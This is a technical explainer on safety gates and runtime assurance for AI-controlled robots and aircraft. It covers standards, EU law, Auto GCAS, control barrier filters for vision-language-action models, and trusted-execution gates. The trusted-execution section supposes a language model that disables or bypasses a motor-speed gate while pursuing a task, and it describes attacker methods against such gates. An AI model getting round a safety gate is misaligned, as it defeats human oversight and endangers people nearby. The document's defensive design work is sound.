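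The table compares the two causes. It gives hazardous events per million machine-years, and assumes for illustration that one dangerous situation in a million is outside the rules:

| Dangerous situations | Events from hardware failures | Events from situations outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Once a decade | 44 | 0.1 |
| Once a year | 438 | 1 |
| Once a month | 840 | 12 |
| Once a day | 875 | 365 |
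| Once an hour | 876 | 8,760 |

With these numbers, uncovered situations begin to outnumber hardware failures at between two and three dangerous situations a day. The one-in-a-million share is invented, and the true share for a robot driven by a language model could be much higher. It could also change whenever the hospital installs a new model or gives the arm a new job. But the total would grow more slowly if staff investigated the first event and corrected the design.

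The model's behavior therefore still matters behind a safety layer, though less than it would without one. The hardware's reliability figure doesn't show the benefit of a better model. If a better model reduces dangerous situations from one an hour to one a day, hardware failures cause almost as many hazardous events as before, but those from situations the layer doesn't cover fall by 96%.

The demand rate also affects the rating. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the general standard IEC 61508, has separate targets for functions that act rarely and functions that act often. The edition now in force sets the boundary between them at one demand a year. On these failure figures alone, the example would meet SIL 3 with one demand per decade but only SIL 2 with daily demands. An AI that triggers the safety function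 more often can therefore lower the rating of the same hardware.

The current edition also limits how reliable designers can assume the AI is. Unless they treat a control system as safety-related, they can't claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. So however well the model does in tests, the lowest rate they can assume is about one demand on the safety layer per decade.

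### Standards in preparation

ISO/IEC is developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to ISO/IEC's proposal for part 2. Part 1 contains the requirements, which engineers are to use together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. Part 2 contains guidance, and part 3 contains worked examples. ISO/IEC's project record shows that the vote on part 3's committee draft, a version that national standards bodies comment on, closed on April 11, 2026.

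The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The final vote on the third edition's first part closed on November 13, 2026, and IEC lists a clarification of the scope for AI among the main changes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

A 2025 draft of that scope, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, uses the classes from TR 5469. The standard would apply to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440. For class III, the draft mentions only the hardware that runs the software. If the final text keeps this wording, IEC 61508 would offer no route for a language model inside a safety function, though a company that kept the model outside would not need one.

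According to IEC, the new part on software adds requirements for offline support tools, which could matter to engineers who use a model to write or check safety programs. It also adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. IEC reports that the part on hardware has new requirements for common-cause failures, which undermine independence.

The third edition gives less guidance on attackers. It requires designers to consider malicious interference when they analyze hazards, but they must look to other standards for ways to prevent it.

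### European law

In the European Union, the legal requirements come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. Its exclusions do not include hospitals, so it can cover the pharmacy's arm even though the standard for industrial robot installations leaves out healthcare.

The regulation also treats AI inside a safety function more strictly than AI outside one. A European Parliament summary lists six product categories that an independent body must assess before sale. Two cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function, either as a separate component or built into a machine. A neural network that controls when the arm stops could fall into these categories, but a language model that only selects and moves packages would not, as long as conventional equipment performs the safety functions.

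The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so the boundary is unclear. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. Engineers might take it to mean a system that keeps learning after installation, but if it also includes networks whose training ended before installation, most AI-based person detectors would need an independent assessment.

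Makers of machinery with high-risk AI had faced overlapping requirements under these rules and the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery to a section of the AI Act's annex where most of the act's requirements don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*.

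The same law narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI that serves only automation or convenience does not perform a safety function merely because it is part of a machine. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people. A language model controlling an unguarded robot arm seems to fit that definition. An effective safety layer would give the manufacturer a good argument that the model's failure does not endanger anyone, though the wording is not conclusive.

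Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes the change because AI increasingly does protective tasks that mechanical guards or people used to do. Timing adds little to that concern, because the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products now start on the same date in August 2028. Whether workers lose protection depends mainly on what the Commission writes into the new requirements.

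### Advice for industrial plants

Cybersecurity agencies have taken a firmer position on language models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity center and seven partners, including the FBI and agencies in Britain and Germany. Operational technology means computer systems that control physical equipment, such as a dam or a wastewater plant. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information.

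The agencies don't rule out AI control, but they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to update their safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI can fail. This resembles the storeroom arrangement, where a model may direct the arm but has no control over whether it stops.

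The guidance is voluntary and dates from December 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the point about reliability may weaken. Two of the agencies' other concerns depend less on a model's average performance: AI systems may respond too slowly for a control process, and auditors may be unable to trace why a model made a decision.

### A prototype with AI inside the safety chain

Some engineers want AI in the safety function anyway because a light curtain can't distinguish a pharmacist from a trolley. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that detects people with a neural network. It runs on two identical low-cost processor boards, each with its own memory, power supply and watchdog timer. The boards process camera images independently, exchange regular signals to show that they are running, and measure each other's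 supply voltage.

The system divides the floor into three zones. The robot runs at full speed when people are far away, slows down as they come closer, and makes a category 1 stop when someone enters the inner zone. A language model helped derive the distance rule from the text of ISO 13849-1, and engineers are meant to verify its output. The model was used only at the design stage and is not used for decisions while the robot is moving. The prototype thus uses AI both inside a safety function and as a design tool.

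Huang and colleagues measured the system's response time over 10,000 processing cycles in three scenes. It took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average from camera image to safety decision, and 58 milliseconds in the slowest case. They present 58 milliseconds as an upper bound, but 10,000 cycles amount to only minutes of operation, and longer delays could be too rare to show up in that time.

They also deliberately caused four kinds of fault. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 ms, a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms, and a missing signal from the other board in 52 ms. Detecting a sensor fault took about 2 seconds because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers more than 3 meters in that time, so safety depends on the other board still having a good view. Restarting a board after a serious fault took about 40 seconds,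 during which the other board worked alone.

These tests show that the electronics respond quickly and can detect some of their own faults, but not how often the network fails to detect a person, because Huang and colleagues report no miss rate. The second board may not prevent many of these misses. If both boards run the same network on similar images, both could miss a person in an unusual posture or behind a shelf while working correctly, so neither would detect a fault.

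The study also gives no PFHD figure. Huang and colleagues describe the design as a path toward PL d but don't claim certification. Their more ambitious functions, recognizing unusual objects and dangerous behavior, ran on a separate workstation. These averaged 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and object recognition fell to 0.45 on one dataset. A light curtain can't do either task, but its maker can state the minimum thickness of object it can detect.

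## How does a gate decide which commands to refuse?

The light curtain stops the storeroom arm even when the language model is moving it away from the pharmacist. A gate that examines commands can instead let the harmless ones through, so the machine keeps working. When a command breaks a limit, the gate can block it, change it to the nearest permitted value, or replace it with another command, such as braking.

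### Fixed limits

The simplest gate compares each command with fixed numbers. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide for running learned controllers on real robots, places several such checks between the controller and the motor driver. The gate first blocks anything that isn't a valid number, since a software fault can produce an infinite or undefined value. It then limits each joint's target to that joint's safe range.

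A target inside that range can still be dangerous. If a joint is at −90 degrees and the next target is +90, both values are permitted, but the target would jump 180 degrees in one step. The gate therefore also limits how far the target can move per step. With a limit of 1 degree per step and 100 steps a second, the swing takes at least 1.8 seconds.

These checks need only the command, the previous command and a clock, so a faulty sensor can't affect them. A cap on force also requires a measurement of the motor's current.

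Trimming keeps the robot moving, but in a way that nobody planned. If the gate slows only one joint of the arm, the hand leaves its planned path and may hit a shelf. Slowing all the joints by the same factor avoids this.

If commands stop arriving, a watchdog timer makes the gate hold the last safe target or put the robot in its safe state. UniLabSim recommends testing the gate alone before connecting it to a motor, by sending it an invalid number and an out-of-range target, and by cutting off commands mid-run.

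A fixed limit has to suit the worst case. If the delivery robot must move slowly when a corridor is crowded, a fixed speed limit also slows it in an empty corridor at night.

### Limits that depend on the machine's state

A gate with sensors can change its limits as conditions change. Millions of machines have some such limit, but the details are rarely as public as they are for openpilot, a driver assistance program from comma.ai that steers a car within its lane and controls its speed. A neural network plans the car's path from camera images. The commands then pass through the panda, a separate board that has its own microcontroller and connects to the car's internal network.

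*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, explains the board's main rule, which is to block the program's control commands when a variable named "controls_allowed" is off. The variable switches on when the driver turns on cruise control and off when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. The documentation of opendbc, comma.ai's library of car interfaces, adds that the board sends nothing at startup until the software selects a safety mode. Release versions of the firmware disable the mode that would let every message through.

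While control is allowed, the board limits how strongly the program can steer, accelerate and brake. According to *Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move 1 meter sideways under these limits. At 30 meters per second, it travels 27 meters in that time. In 2018, comma.ai capped acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 3.5 m/s².

None of these rules depends on the neural network, so comma.ai tells users they may change the model as long as they don't change the board's code or the driver monitoring. The company has also changed the model a great deal. The driving model in *openpilot 0.11* learned entirely inside a simulator that is also a neural network, and the model's commands still have to pass through the same kind of gate.

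The design relies on a driver who is paying attention. If the network steers gently toward a barrier, every command may stay within the limits, and the driver has to correct the car. comma.ai can treat doing nothing as always safe because blocking a command returns the car to someone who is ready to drive it. A driver looking at a phone would probably not react within 0.9 seconds, so openpilot also monitors the driver with a camera. The hospital's arm has no such supervisor, so nobody would be ready to stop it if it drifted toward a pharmacist at a permitted speed.

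A limit that depends on a measurement also fails when the measurement is wrong. The power steering in many cars allows more torque at low speed, to help with parking. If the steering unit receives a false speed of 5 miles per hour on a highway, it applies its low-speed limit as designed and gives the program the extra torque. When comma.ai's engineers tried this in a Prius on a closed airstrip, one of them thought the car would flip.

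### Acting while recovery is still possible

A limit on the current state can come too late. Suppose the delivery robot rolls toward an open stairwell at 1.5 meters per second. Its brakes act 0.2 seconds after the gate's command and then slow it by 1 meter per second every second. Its stopping distance is

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 meters

If the gate acts only when the robot is 1 meter from the top step, the robot is still on level floor, but it will reach the edge at about 0.9 meters per second whatever the gate does. The gate has to act at least 1.425 meters before the top step. If it checks the position ten times a second, it has to act another 0.15 meters earlier, because the robot travels that far between checks.

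To do this, the gate must measure position and speed, and it needs a map of the stairs and a model of the brakes. The brake model matters a lot because on a wet floor that halves the braking, the stopping distance grows to 2.55 meters. A designer who allows for wet floors gives up more than a meter of usable corridor on dry days.

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha set out a general method based on this idea, called the Simplex architecture. It has two controllers and a monitor. The complex controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. The simple controller may do the job badly or not at all, but engineers have verified that it can keep the machine safe if it takes over in any state within a known region. The complex controller runs until the machine is about to leave that region, and then the monitor switches control to the simple one.

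In the hospital, the language model and planner are the complex controller, and the simple one might only brake. Any error in the model is tolerable as long as the monitor, the brakes and the calculated region are right, so the engineers can replace the model without verifying it. A safety PLC has the same advantage, but it usually removes the power, whereas the simple controller in a Simplex design may have to keep controlling the machine because some machines, such as aircraft in flight, can't just stop.

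Aviation engineers call the broader approach runtime assurance, and the standards organization ASTM has published a standard practice for it, F3269. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) describe flight tests of NASA software built this way. They wanted small civil aircraft to have a system that already protects fighter pilots.

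### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. Pilots often crash undamaged aircraft because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The system continually predicts the aircraft's path from its position and motion, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash and the pilot doesn't react, it replaces the pilot's commands with its own, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and then returns control. The unverified controller here is a human, but the method would be the same for an AI.

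Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* recounts a 2016 rescue. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor could only keep calling on the radio for him to recover. The student would have died in less than four seconds, but the jet rolled upright, climbed and leveled off.

The system entered service in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated, so the total may be higher by now. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes. Technicians were still expanding and upgrading it in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force photo report *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision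 avoidance system* (2026).

Shapiro writes that before the system entered service, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries had been a random sample of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 fail. But testers choose their conditions, so the rescues in service are valuable separate evidence.

The designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, such as throwing the aircraft out of control. Second, it must not interfere with normal flying, which for a fighter includes flying low and diving at targets. Third, it must prevent collisions. One reason for this order is that pilots can switch off a system that annoys them. LeClair and colleagues note that civil pilots often ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off needlessly. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found in *Trust-Based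 Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that test pilots' trust depended on the algorithm not activating needlessly and on its recoveries resembling what a pilot would do.

To avoid interfering with the pilot, the system waits until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft. It can wait longer if the aircraft can pull up harder. One g only holds an aircraft level, so a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to curve its path upward, and a 2 g pull leaves about 1 g. The 2 g pull therefore needs roughly four times the height and has to start much earlier, when the pilot may not have intended to fly any lower.

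This is a problem for small civil aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 g. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture* reports that a civil version prevented 98.5% of collisions across more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when researchers tested it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totaling over 3,000 hours, it would have taken over unnecessarily on more than 30% of the flights, especially near airports. An aircraft has to approach the ground to land, so a gate that checks only its path can misclassify a landing as a crash.

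LeClair and colleagues had better results with NASA's software. They report few needless activations in 61 hours of flight tests, including flights near airports, but also found critical deficiencies. They think letting the system choose among several escape routes, such as turning away instead of only climbing, would allow gentler maneuvers without more false alarms. They say the requirements for the military version allow only a low rate of needless activations, but they give no figure.

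A gate that can take control of an aircraft could also crash it. In the civil design, Auto GCAS sends its commands to the ordinary autopilot, which limits how fast and how far the controls move, whatever the command. These fixed limits protect the aircraft from a fault in the more complex gate.

Designers also have to decide whether a person can overrule the gate. Pilots wanted the final say, so the test team on an early version let them override a recovery at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, quotes team member Mark Skoog as saying that even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below the minimum altitude. When the system takes over, there is almost no height left for a mistake. The testers became less sure that pilots should always be able to override it, but Lockheed Martin says the system in service has an override.

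### Trimming commands with a control barrier function

A complete handover interrupts the task, which is acceptable for a fighter jet that needs it once in years but not for a robot arm that passes people all day. A control barrier function instead lets a gate trim commands gradually as the machine approaches a limit.

The engineer first chooses a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. For an arm that must stay 0.5 meters from a person, h can be the measured distance minus 0.5. The gate then accepts only commands that satisfy

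dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the margin may shrink. The arm may approach fast when h is large, but not at all when h reaches zero.

Several commands usually satisfy the condition, and the gate picks the one closest to the request:

minimize ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here u is the command that the gate sends on. Suppose the person stands still 0.8 meters from the arm and α is 2 per second. The margin is 0.3 meters, so it may shrink by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 meters per second. If the planner requests an approach at 1.0 meters per second, the gate cuts it to 0.6. At a distance of 0.6 meters, the limit is 0.2 meters per second. If the arm keeps approaching at the limit, the margin falls as 0.3 × e^(−2t), so about 4 centimeters remain after one second, and the margin never reaches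 zero.

Because the gate changes as little as possible, it leaves movement in other directions alone. If the planner also requests 0.5 meters per second sideways, the arm still moves sideways at that speed. A request to move away from the person passes unchanged.

A larger α lets the arm work faster near people but requires harder braking. While the gate is trimming, the arm's speed is α × h, so it must decelerate at α times its speed. With α at 2 and a speed of 0.6 meters per second, this is 1.2 m/s², which many arms can manage. With α at 10, the gate would not slow an arm approaching at 1.0 meter per second until the margin was 0.1 meters, and the arm would then have to brake at 10 m/s². An arm that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² needs 0.2 meters to stop, so it would end up 0.1 meters inside the forbidden zone. For machines like this, engineers include the stopping distance in h.

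The mathematics guarantees that a margin that starts positive will stay positive, provided that the measurements are exact, the machine does what the gate commands, and some permitted command always exists. People can easily break the last condition. If the person in the example walks toward the arm at 1.6 meters per second, the margin may shrink at only 0.6 meters per second, so the arm has to retreat at 1.0 meter per second. If a wall blocks the arm's retreat, no command can keep the margin within that limit, and the designer must have chosen in advance what the gate does.

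### Filters behind vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a plain-language instruction directly into robot movements. It can complete its task while knocking over objects in the way. In 2025 and 2026, several groups put control barrier functions between one of these models, π0.5, and a robot arm. They mostly used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles placed near the target or in the arm's path.

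*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark and a filter named AEGIS. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model names the object in the scene most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply its position and shape. The filter wraps one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's hand, and uses the gap between the ellipsoids as h.

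Collisions fell from 83% of episodes to 31%, and task success rose from 58% to 68%. An arm that knocks over an obstacle often blocks its own way to the target, so avoiding collisions also helped the arm complete tasks. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54% to 46%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that the model rarely met in training, such as unusually high above the table, where it may behave erratically and never get back to the task.

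AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start, so it is poorly suited to moving obstacles. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) update all the positions at every step. They found that one small part of π0.5's network reliably indicates which object the model is about to approach. Their filter treats that object as the target and every other object as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, collisions averaged 27% with their filter, compared with 71% with a filter that used a position fixed at the start and 76% with no filter. With stationary obstacles, the fixed-position filter did slightly better than theirs, but its position came from exact simulator data that a real robot wouldn't have.

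Both filters protect only the hand, so the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and follows the obstacle by tracking points on it in the camera image. Over six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, the collision rate fell from 66% to 27% under a strict definition that counts moving the obstacle by more than a millimeter. Counting only episodes in which the robot touched the obstacle, the rate fell from 54% to 13%.

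The table gives the main results. The studies used different obstacles and counted collisions differently, so their results can't be used to rank the filters.

| Study | Obstacles | Collisions without and with the filter | Task success without and with the filter | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stationary | 83%, 31% | 58%, 68% | 0.36 ms, without perception |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76%, 27% | 69%, 69% | 49 ms, with perception |
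| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 66%, 27% | 63%, 61% | 2.2 ms, plus about 3 ms for tracking every fifth step |

The barrier calculation takes almost no time. Finding the objects takes much longer. The filter by Park and colleagues used 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors. Agarwal ran everything on a laptop processor by tracking a few points instead of analyzing each image from scratch.

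Agarwal also tried the filter on a real arm while someone carried the obstacle across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with the simulations.

### When the distance comes from a learned model

A safety PLC receives a signal from a light curtain with a known failure rate, but these filters get their distances from neural networks, and the guarantee applies only to the estimated distance. Suppose the person in the earlier example is 0.6 meters away, but the estimate is 0.8. The gate permits 0.6 meters per second when it should permit 0.2. If the error persists, the arm can come within 0.3 meters of the person while the gate calculates a distance of 0.5.

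If an engineer knows that the error never exceeds 0.2 meters, adding 0.2 meters to the minimum distance solves the problem, though it reduces the working space. A learned detector has no such bound. It may be accurate to a centimeter on most images and then miss a person altogether, in which case the gate can't calculate h.

Hu and colleagues state this condition in their proof, which assumes that the system identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the hand. They blame most of the remaining collisions on perception. Agarwal measured its share in one condition, in which the obstacle moved 30 centimeters and then stopped. Without a filter, the arm disturbed the obstacle in 46% of episodes:

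- With a position fixed at the start, the figure was 30%.
- With the camera tracking the obstacle, it was 22%.
- With the exact shape and movement from the simulator, it was 18%.

Better perception would therefore have prevented only a small part of the remaining collisions in this test. The filter also leaves the elbow and upper arm uncovered, only approximates how each part of the arm will move, and does not account for the obstacle's speed.

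Another, more worrying kind of error does not show up in averages. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object even though every step of the calculation was correct.

Park and colleagues' filter takes part of its information from the model it is supposed to check, so the two can share a fault, which an independent safety layer has to prevent. If the model mistakes a person's hand for the package and reaches for it, the filter may also classify the hand as the target and remove it from the list of obstacles. The filter treats everything as an obstacle when the signal is unclear, but this would not catch a confident mistake.

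The filters also differ in what they do when no permitted command exists. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's current version records the problem and carries out the model's original command, so it fails to block unsafe commands in the most dangerous situations. That is reasonable in an experiment with bottles and boxes, but a product would need a safe fallback.

Even the best of these results is far from the one dangerous failure in ten million hours required of a safety function. The benchmark deliberately puts obstacles in the way, so a collision rate of 27% doesn't predict what would happen in a pharmacy, but even the most favorable conditions would not bring the rate down to that level. Feng and colleagues recommend combining runtime assurance with hardware safeguards. In the storeroom, a filter could steer the arm around a trolley and avoid many needless stops,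 while the light curtain and the safety PLC would still cut the power when a pharmacist walks in.

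## How does trusted execution protect the gate from other software?

A filter that steers an arm around a trolley is a program that often runs on the same computer as the AI model. Suppose the delivery robot uses one Linux computer for its planner, its network connection and a gate that limits the arm to 0.25 meters per second near people. An intruder who gains administrator rights can change the limit to 2.5, shut the gate down, or send commands straight to the motor driver. A language model with permission to run programs there could do the same while trying to finish a task.

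Ordinary machines do little to stop untrusted software from controlling their motors. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) describes a drone whose Linux computer sends routes to an autopilot over a serial cable. Habeeb and Chen confirmed that any program on the Linux computer could crash the drone by commanding the autopilot to shut off the motors. In *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023), Hasan and Mohan planted code in the controller of a small wheeled rover, and the code switched off one motor. Nothing checked the command, and the rover stalled mid-route.

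### Three places for the gate

The simplest remedy is a separate microcontroller, like the panda board between openpilot and the car. It has its own processor and memory, and the motor driver is wired only to it. The main computer can send it messages but can't reach its memory, so an intruder would need to exploit a flaw in how the board handles messages or updates. The board also keeps running if Linux crashes. It needs its own sensors, because an intruder could falsify any distance or speed the main computer reports.

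A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids the extra board. It is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system, so other software can't alter the code running in it. Arm's TrustZone is the leading TEE for microcontrollers, according to *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026). TrustZone divides the software on a chip into a Secure world and a Non-Secure world. The same processor core runs both in turn, and the hardware stops Non-Secure code from reading or writing Secure memory. *SMARM+* (2026), a study of integrity checks on small devices, notes that this protection holds even if an attacker controls all the Non-Secure software, including its operating system. Non-Secure code can call the Secure world only at a few fixed entry points, so it can't skip part of a check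 by jumping into the middle of it.

The third option is to keep everything on one processor and trust the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and devices. Linux has nearly 40 million lines of code, far too many to verify. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000, and in 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 system keeps programs out of each other's memory. Linux can run as a guest inside one compartment while the gate runs in another. The proofs assume that the hardware works as documented, and they do not show that the gate itself is correct.

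A separate chip gives the strongest isolation. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) points out that TEEs built into a main processor share its internal parts with untrusted software, which makes switching between the two fast but gives attackers more to exploit. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on all the major designs. An external security chip shares no such parts, but communicating with it is slower. Most robots already have a microcontroller near the motors, so the gate can often go there at little cost. A TEE inside that microcontroller can then protect the gate from the rest of the firmware.

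### Secure boot and control of the motor

Isolation doesn't protect the gate if an attacker can replace it before the machine starts. Secure boot prevents this with a chain of signatures. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the power comes on, a small permanent program checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the next one in the same way. The chip also needs a version counter that only goes up, so that an attacker can't install an old release with a valid signature and a known flaw.

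Secure boot checks software only as it loads. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone et al., 2025), a study of TEEs in control systems, stresses that secure boot does nothing against an attacker who exploits a memory error in a running program. The signed program is still in place, but it follows the attacker's instructions. The TEE is meant to limit the damage in this case.

To keep other software from bypassing the gate, the TEE must be the only software that can reach the motor. A processor accesses the motor interface through a set of memory addresses, which TrustZone can reserve for the Secure world just as it reserves ordinary memory. A TrustZone chip always starts in the Secure world, so the protected code can reserve the motor interface before Linux loads. Linux must then send each motor command through the gate.

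Some research prototypes lack this last step. Hasan and Mohan (2019), in *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks*, present Contego-TEE, which adds code to the Linux kernel that intercepts each motor command and sends it to the Secure world for checking. This stops a malicious application, but an intruder who controls the kernel could remove the added code and write to the motor directly, unless the hardware reserves the interface for the Secure world. The prototype ran OP-TEE, a Secure-world operating system, on a Raspberry Pi 3, which can't reserve the interface. OP-TEE's documentation page *Raspberry Pi 3* warns that this setup is not secure, because the board lacks the hardware to protect memory and peripherals or to support secure boot. Experiments on the board therefore measure how long a check takes but don't demonstrate protection against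 an intruder in the kernel.

### SCATE

Hasan and Mohan later used the same board for SCATE ("selective checking and trusted execution"). Its gate contains rules that specify which commands are allowed in each state of the machine. Their rover follows a line on the floor. If it is left of the line, the only valid steering command is to turn right, and if it is on the line, the only valid command is to go forward. The wheel speeds must also stay within a fixed range. When the controller issues a command, the processor switches to the Secure world, and the gate reads the rover's state and blocks the command if it breaks a rule.

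The switch is slow. It took about 66 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi and 2 milliseconds in a second setup, which ran a simpler operating system on Arm's simulation of a Cortex-M33 microcontroller. The rover's controller runs every 200 milliseconds and issues four commands each time. Checking all four took 261 milliseconds, so the controller would have missed its deadline in every cycle. Late commands can make a machine unstable.

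SCATE therefore checks a random subset of the commands. If it always checked the same ones, an attacker would alter the others. Hasan and Mohan treat the choice as a game in which the designer commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker then picks which commands to alter. The designer weights each command by importance, and an optimization program finds probabilities that favor the important ones. In one of their examples, a rover issues three commands and has time to check two. It checks the first and third in half of all cycles, the first and second in a quarter, and the second and third in the remaining quarter.

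They tested four machines, with 1,000 simulated attacks on each:

| Machine | Attack | Cycle | Commands checked | Average detection time | 99% detected within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | Sets one wheel too fast | 200 ms | 2 of 4 | 1 cycle | 3 cycles |
| Drone controller | Sends a wrong signal to one propeller | 200 ms | 2 of 5 | 2 cycles | 8 cycles |
| Robot arm | Sets a wrong joint angle | 250 ms | 2 of 4 | 3 cycles | 12 cycles |
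| Syringe pump | Injects extra fluid | 300 ms | 3 of 7 | 2 cycles | 8 cycles |

All four controllers met their deadlines with SCATE and missed them when the gate checked every command.

Because the gate checks only some commands, some altered ones reach the motor. If it picks two of four commands with equal probability, it misses a given command half the time. An attacker who alters that command in every cycle has about a 3% chance, or (1/2)⁵, of going undetected for five cycles, which last one second on the rover. An attacker who needs only one harmful command succeeds half the time. On the robot arm, detection took an average of three cycles, which suggests that the gate checked the altered command only about one time in three, less often than the one time in two that equal probabilities would predict.

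Hasan and Mohan argue that a machine's inertia makes short delays tolerable. In their simulation, an attacker switched off a drone's propellers for up to eight cycles, and the drone lost some height but didn't crash. However, eight cycles of 200 milliseconds last 1.6 seconds, and a hovering drone without thrust falls about 12 meters in that time, so the argument applies only to drones flying high enough. The argument is also weak for a robot arm beside a person. Twelve cycles of 250 milliseconds last 3 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 0.25 meters per second to travel 75 centimeters.

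Random checking also conflicts with giving the TEE sole control of the motor, because the commands that SCATE doesn't check go to the motor without entering the Secure world. An intruder who controls Linux could send every command that way. Hasan and Mohan suggest passing several commands to the Secure world in a single switch. By their figures, this would remove the need for random checking on the rover, since one 66-millisecond switch fits into a 200-millisecond cycle.

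### Faster checks

The 66 milliseconds are not fixed by the hardware, since Contego-TEE added only about 20 milliseconds per cycle on the same board, including the check. The worst of its 10,000 trials took 43 milliseconds. One likely reason for the difference is that Contego-TEE called the Secure world from inside the Linux kernel, while SCATE went through more layers of software.

Longari and colleagues measured far shorter times on a real Cortex-M33 board. Switching took 8 microseconds in one direction and 4 in the other. They used the board for anti-lock brakes, where the gate compares wheel slip with bounds calculated from the brake controller's design. The check took 15 microseconds if the gate looked the bounds up in a table and 490 if it calculated them each time. Including switching, the total was 27 or 502 microseconds in a 5,000-microsecond control cycle, so the gate could check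 every cycle.

| System | Hardware | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCATE | Raspberry Pi 3 | Switching | about 66 ms |
| Contego-TEE | Raspberry Pi 3 | Switching and check | about 20 ms on average |
| SCATE | Simulated Cortex-M33 | Switching | 2 ms |
| CyFence | Real Cortex-M33 | Switching and check | 0.027 or 0.502 ms |

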